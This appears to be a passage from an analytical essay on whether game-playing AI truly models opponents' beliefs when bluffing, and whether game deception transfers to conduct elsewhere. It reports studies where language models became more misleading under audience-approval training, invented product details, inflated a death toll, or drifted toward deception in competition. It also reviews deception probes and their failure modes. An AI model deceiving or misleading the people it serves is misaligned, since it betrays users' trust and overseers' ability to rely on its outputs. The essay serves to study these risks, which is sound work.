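In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) ran two tests of this kind. In the first, 25 chimpanzees learned whether they could see through a mask, and then watched an experimenter hold it to her face and turn towards an object. The chimpanzees followed her gaze in about 60% of trials, whether or not they had been able to see through the mask.

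In the second test, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from one of two boxes. Both lids looked opaque to the chimpanzees, but they had earlier seen through one lid from another angle. The experimenter could see through that lid, and pulled the food away if she saw a hand. The chimpanzees chose the box with the truly opaque lid about 56% of the time, significantly more than chance. They showed no such preference in a control where they chose between an opaque and a transparent lid after the experimenter had left the room. They also didn't improve over the trials, so they probably hadn't learned which box to choose during the test.

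In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the goggles method with a false belief. They assigned 47 apes to learn that a barrier was either opaque or see-through. The apes then watched a film in which an actor went behind an identical-looking barrier while another character moved an object and took it away. Unlike apes that knew the barrier as see-through, those that knew it as opaque looked longer at the box where the actor had last seen the object, as if they expected him to search there. The difference was significant (p = 0.033), but only 30 apes looked at the boxes at the critical moment, and the two groups did not differ in where they looked first.

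These results make the simplest behavioural rules unlikely, but they don't establish that apes represent beliefs. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that an ape could learn from its own experience which barriers block the view, then expect people to search for an object where it was when they last had a clear line of sight to it. Henley and Povinelli similarly argue that an ape that has learned that an empty frame hides nothing can work out that the frame doesn't come between a person and a banana, without any idea of what seeing is. In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, Andrews argues that even the experiment Povinelli and Vonk propose is open to their own objection. She suggests testing whether apes look for explanations of odd behaviour instead of whether they predict behaviour.

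For bluffing, the more serious gap is between knowing what information someone has and knowing what she infers from it. Kano and colleagues discuss a theory that infants, and perhaps apes, have a simple system that tracks where others last encountered an object but can't track mistaken beliefs about what the object is. A bluff depends on this kind of mistaken belief, because the opponent knows where the card is but is wrong about which card it is.

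Chimpanzees have done badly when they had to account for how something looks to a rival. In *Differing views*, they competed for food sticks of the same size, one of which looked longer from the rival's side. They seemed to predict that the rival would take that stick, but they also preferred it themselves. When the researchers changed the set-up to remove this preference, the chimpanzees no longer seemed to predict the rival's choice. Six-year-old children succeeded at the task.

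### Goggles for a card player

A program trained by self-play could make the same mistake as those chimpanzees, because it can predict a copy of itself by working out what it would do in the copy's place. To test whether it can do more than this, researchers need opponents whose information or conclusions differ from the program's.

Researchers could adapt the goggles test to the pot-of-1 game with coloured markers. A red marker lets the caller see the bettor's card, and a blue one has no effect. In training, the program plays as the caller with each marker against a scripted bettor, but it never bets against a caller who holds one. In the test, it bets against callers holding either marker. If it applies its own experience to them, it should stop bluffing callers with the red marker but keep bluffing those with the blue one.

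Ordinary self-play would spoil the experiment. The program would play both seats, so as the bettor it would soon learn that callers with red markers always catch its bluffs. This would violate Povinelli and Vonk's second condition. Earlier training may also have affected a recent study of bonobos. Michigan Public's *These bonobos know what you don't know* (2025) reports that some bonobos pointed to hidden food more often when a human partner didn't know where it was. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that earlier trials had taught them that a partner who saw the hiding would hand over the food even without pointing, so they may have pointed less to informed partners because they didn't need to.

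The test would also need controls. Heyes (2015) recommends using the goggles method with inanimate objects and with species unlikely to read minds. For a card game, researchers could replace the caller with a device that folds at random, which should make the markers irrelevant. They could also test a program that only counts folds. If it passed, the test would be flawed. Researchers would also need to interpret a failure by the main program carefully, since the chimpanzees in Karg and colleagues' study failed when they had nothing to gain and succeeded when food was at stake.

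Passing this test would show that the program can apply what it learned in its own seat to an opponent, but it might still represent only the caller's access to the card. In a harder version, the red marker would sometimes show her the wrong card, and only the bettor would know it was wrong. A program that tracked only her access would stop bluffing her, while one that tracked her belief would bluff whenever the card she saw made the bettor's losing hand look like a winner.

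### What each condition requires

What a bluffer needs to represent depends on how much can change between training and play. Pluribus, DeepNash and Ataraxos played a fixed game and did not adjust to individual opponents. Most of the model-based bluffs in *Readable Minds* needed only a prediction of how often a particular player folds. None of these cases required the program to work out what an opponent would conclude from an unfamiliar kind of evidence.

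| Condition | What the bluffer must represent | Whether it needs her belief |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed game, with no attempt to exploit individuals | How often to take each action in each situation | No. Training can find these rates from wins and losses. |
| Fixed opponent, whose habits don't change | How often she folds in each situation | No. Her reasons make no difference while the habit lasts. |
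| Adapting opponent | The parts of the history that change her responses | Not if training covered the way she adapts, though her belief may be the most compact summary. If it didn't, the bluffer needs to represent what drives the change, which for Ada is her belief. |
| New information structure, such as an opponent who has seen the card | What she has seen and what she will conclude from it | Yes, or something that does the same job, if her response depends on what she believes and training never covered the case. |

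## Does bluffing learned in a game carry over to conduct outside it?

Poker players accept that their opponents will bluff, so a program that bluffs wrongs no one. It would be more worrying if learning to bluff made a system more likely to mislead people who hadn't agreed to play. Researchers disagree about whether bluffing programs count as deceptive, and few have tested whether the behaviour carries over outside the game.

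### Is a bluff a case of AI deception?

Park and colleagues list Pluribus among the AI systems that have learned to deceive, along with Cicero and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the video game StarCraft II that sends troops towards places it isn't going to attack. Their evidence about Pluribus is a video of a hand in which it made a large bet without the best cards and the other players folded. They judge a system by whether people would call its pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human. Research on detecting deception in language models sometimes uses the word just as broadly. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) includes bluffs among 16 core types of deception, along with white lies, forgery and backstabbing.

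Noam Brown, who built Pluribus with Tuomas Sandholm, says in BBC News' *Pluribus* that when the program bluffs, "it doesn't view it as deceptive or dishonest", because a bluff is just the way to make the most money. Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* similarly says that the program doesn't see bluffing as a lie, but this is the reporter's wording, not a quotation from Brown. As evidence, Brown gives the reason the program bluffs, which is that its opponents would know to fold if it bet only good hands.

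The two sides agree about what Pluribus does. Pluribus has no concept of honesty, so Brown's remark is true, but it would be equally true of a similar program that had learned to commit fraud. Pluribus's bluffs are deceptive on the functional definitions set out earlier. Yet Park and colleagues' test doesn't account for the fact that poker players have agreed to a game with bluffing in it. People might call a human player's bluff deceptive without taking it as a sign that she cheats her customers. Calling Pluribus's bluffs deceptive likewise doesn't show whether a system would deceive people outside the game, which is what the risks that concern Park and colleagues, such as fraud and election tampering, depend on.

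### What could leave the game

Bluffing learned by Pluribus or DeepNash can't carry over to conduct outside the game. Pluribus takes in poker cards and bets, and can only fold, call or raise. DeepNash takes in a Stratego position and returns a move. Neither program can read a customer's question or write a reply.

The training method carries over to other domains more easily than the learned bluffing does. Brown told BBC News that the research could apply to cyber-security and fraud detection, and Popular Science suggests auctions and negotiations. A program trained by self-play to bid in auctions might well learn to bid misleadingly, but it would learn this from the auctions, not from poker.

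A language model uses the same network to play games, negotiate and give advice. Training it to win at Werewolf changes weights that it also uses to answer customers, so a habit of lying could spread to those answers. But the model's input also shows when it is playing Werewolf, so it could learn to lie only then.

Studies of other skills show that what a model learns from a game only sometimes transfers. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on zero-sum games, including Kuhn poker, and their scores on academic reasoning tests rose by up to 10.5%, although the training contained no problems like those in the tests. In *Playing with Fire*, a small model improved greatly at the cooperative card game Hanabi but couldn't transfer its skill to a setup that gave it less help with the basics of the game.

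Undesirable behaviour can spread too. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites experiments by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples became harmful or deceptive in other areas. Unlike those examples, though, a bluff in poker is ordinary good play.

### Winning over customers, voters and readers

El and Zou tested what can happen when a language model learns from an audience's approval. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members with different personalities, who gave their thoughts and chose the message they preferred.

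El and Zou trained models with two methods. The first trained the model on whichever message the majority chose, and the second also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. Neither method rewarded false statements, and they instructed the models to stay truthful. They tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for claims that misrepresented the source. In head-to-head comparisons, the trained models beat the originals between 50.1% and 57.5% of the time.

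| Task | Model | Misleading before training | After training on preferred messages | After also predicting thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, a trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, another raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

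The relative increases look large because the starting rates were low. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, but that is only about five more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The increase in its misleading social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much less likely to be chance.

The link between misleading and winning is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Qwen's sales pitches won barely more often after training, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The summary's election figures come from two different models, and the correct pairing there is slightly worse than the one reported, since Llama's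 gain of 4.9 points came with 26% more disinformation.

Comparing each model with its untrained version can't separate the effect of competing for approval from the effect of extra training in general. Adding a comparison with a copy trained on randomly picked messages would help. People preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which is some evidence that the messages' appeal was real.

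The experiment shows that a model can become less truthful without any reward for falsehood. The audience chose between messages without checking them against the source, so an invented detail could win approval without penalty. But El and Zou tested each model on the kind of task it had trained for, so a model that exaggerated after learning to sell hadn't carried the habit over from a different activity. It also hadn't learned the habit in a game.

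### Lie detectors in Among Us

Another approach tests whether lying in a game looks the same inside a language model as lying elsewhere. If it does, training that strengthens one might strengthen the other. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, tested for this similarity using seven-player games between language models, two of which played impostors. The models received the rules but no examples of deceptive play and no training in the game.

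The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of Phi-4, a Microsoft model. For one probe, they used texts in which the model had to pretend to be honest or dishonest, none of them from Among Us. They then tested it on the Among Us games, where GPT-4o-mini had labelled each output for lying (an intentional false statement) and deception (anything said or done to mislead). The probe's AUC was 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

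The probe may have reached these high scores by recognising impostors instead of deception. The deception label closely matched the impostor role, and the model's instructions stated its role. A probe that detected only the impostor role would score almost perfectly on deception and somewhat worse on lying, because impostors sometimes tell the truth. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the probes might be detecting words associated with each role.

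Another of their results fits this explanation. The probes trained on pretended dishonesty failed on true and false answers to factual questions with no instruction to deceive. The researchers suggest that the model wasn't trying to be dishonest there, even when the answer was wrong. However, probes trained on those answers also did well in the game, which the explanation doesn't account for.

The same problem affects other hidden-role games. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that in Werewolf, whether lying is a good strategy depends largely on whether the player is a werewolf, and suggests testing detectors across related games. *Telling FIBS* (2026) separates role from falsehood with a set of about 6,500 Among Us statements that includes impostors who say nothing false and crewmates who lie. Crewmates rarely lie on their own, so the researchers told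 the models to assert specific falsehoods in all 1,616 examples of crewmates lying.

Lie detectors can also fail on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies from open-source models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors barely beat models that had only been told what to look for, and larger models without this training often did better.

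Even a perfect detector would show only that dishonesty can be read from a model's activations. To test whether that internal signal also affects what a model says, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso steered Llama 3.3 70B during play using internal features related to honesty. Small adjustments did not change how the impostors played, and larger ones made them hallucinate.

### Honesty after game training

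Few studies train a language model on a competitive game and then measure its honesty elsewhere. He, Li and colleagues (2026) did both in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They tested their models on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news, but the conclusions in the abstract concern how the models play and cooperate. The game results still show how far skill at hiding a role transfers.

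The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the turns of stronger models in games they had won. They then used reinforcement learning on three hidden-role games, including Werewolf, rewarding wins and penalizing losses and answers the program couldn't read. The training opponent was always Gemma-3-27B. They tested the model on those three games and three new ones, against both Gemma and an opponent not used in training, Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives its win rates across all six games, with each rate based on 360 matches.

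| Side and opponent | No training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma | 26% | 44% | 61% |
| Majority, against the new opponent | 31% | 41% | 57% |
| Hidden side, against Gemma | 46% | 52% | 74% |
| Hidden side, against the new opponent | 27% | 38% | 38% |

Reinforcement learning made the model better at finding hidden players, whichever opponent it faced. It also made the model much better at hiding from Gemma, but no better at hiding from a new opponent. The model had probably learned what Gemma in particular would believe or overlook.

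The skill didn't spread to other kinds of bluffing either. When He and colleagues entered models of three sizes in a tournament of 17 games, reinforcement learning raised their ratings in hidden-role games but made no significant difference in the bluffing category. Training on wins also encouraged some openness, because players on the majority side do better when they share what they know. However, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that rewarding only wins doesn't reliably teach models to play hidden-role games.

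Win rates measure skill, however, and a model that is willing to mislead a trusting user doesn't need much skill to do it. *Evolving Deception* (2026) comes closer to testing willingness. Agents that adapted to win in competition drifted towards deception without being told to, and deceptive strategies worked better in new competitive settings than honest ones did. The agents still had rivals to beat in those settings, so the finding doesn't show that they would deceive someone who had asked them for help.

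There is better evidence that honesty training carries over in the opposite direction, from outside a game into it. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which frontier models behaved deceptively 73% of the time on average, with rates from 6% to 100%. The researchers applied two honesty methods that others had developed elsewhere. The first, adjusting the model's activations, reduced deception by Qwen3.6-27B steadily as the adjustment was strengthened. The second, a form of honesty training, reduced deception to about the same rate. The researchers speculate that models acquire general dispositions in training and express them wherever similar incentives arise.

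If that is right, training a model to deceive in games could make it less honest outside them. But the experiment doesn't establish this, because the two honesty methods aim to make a model truthful everywhere, while training on a game rewards deception only in the game.
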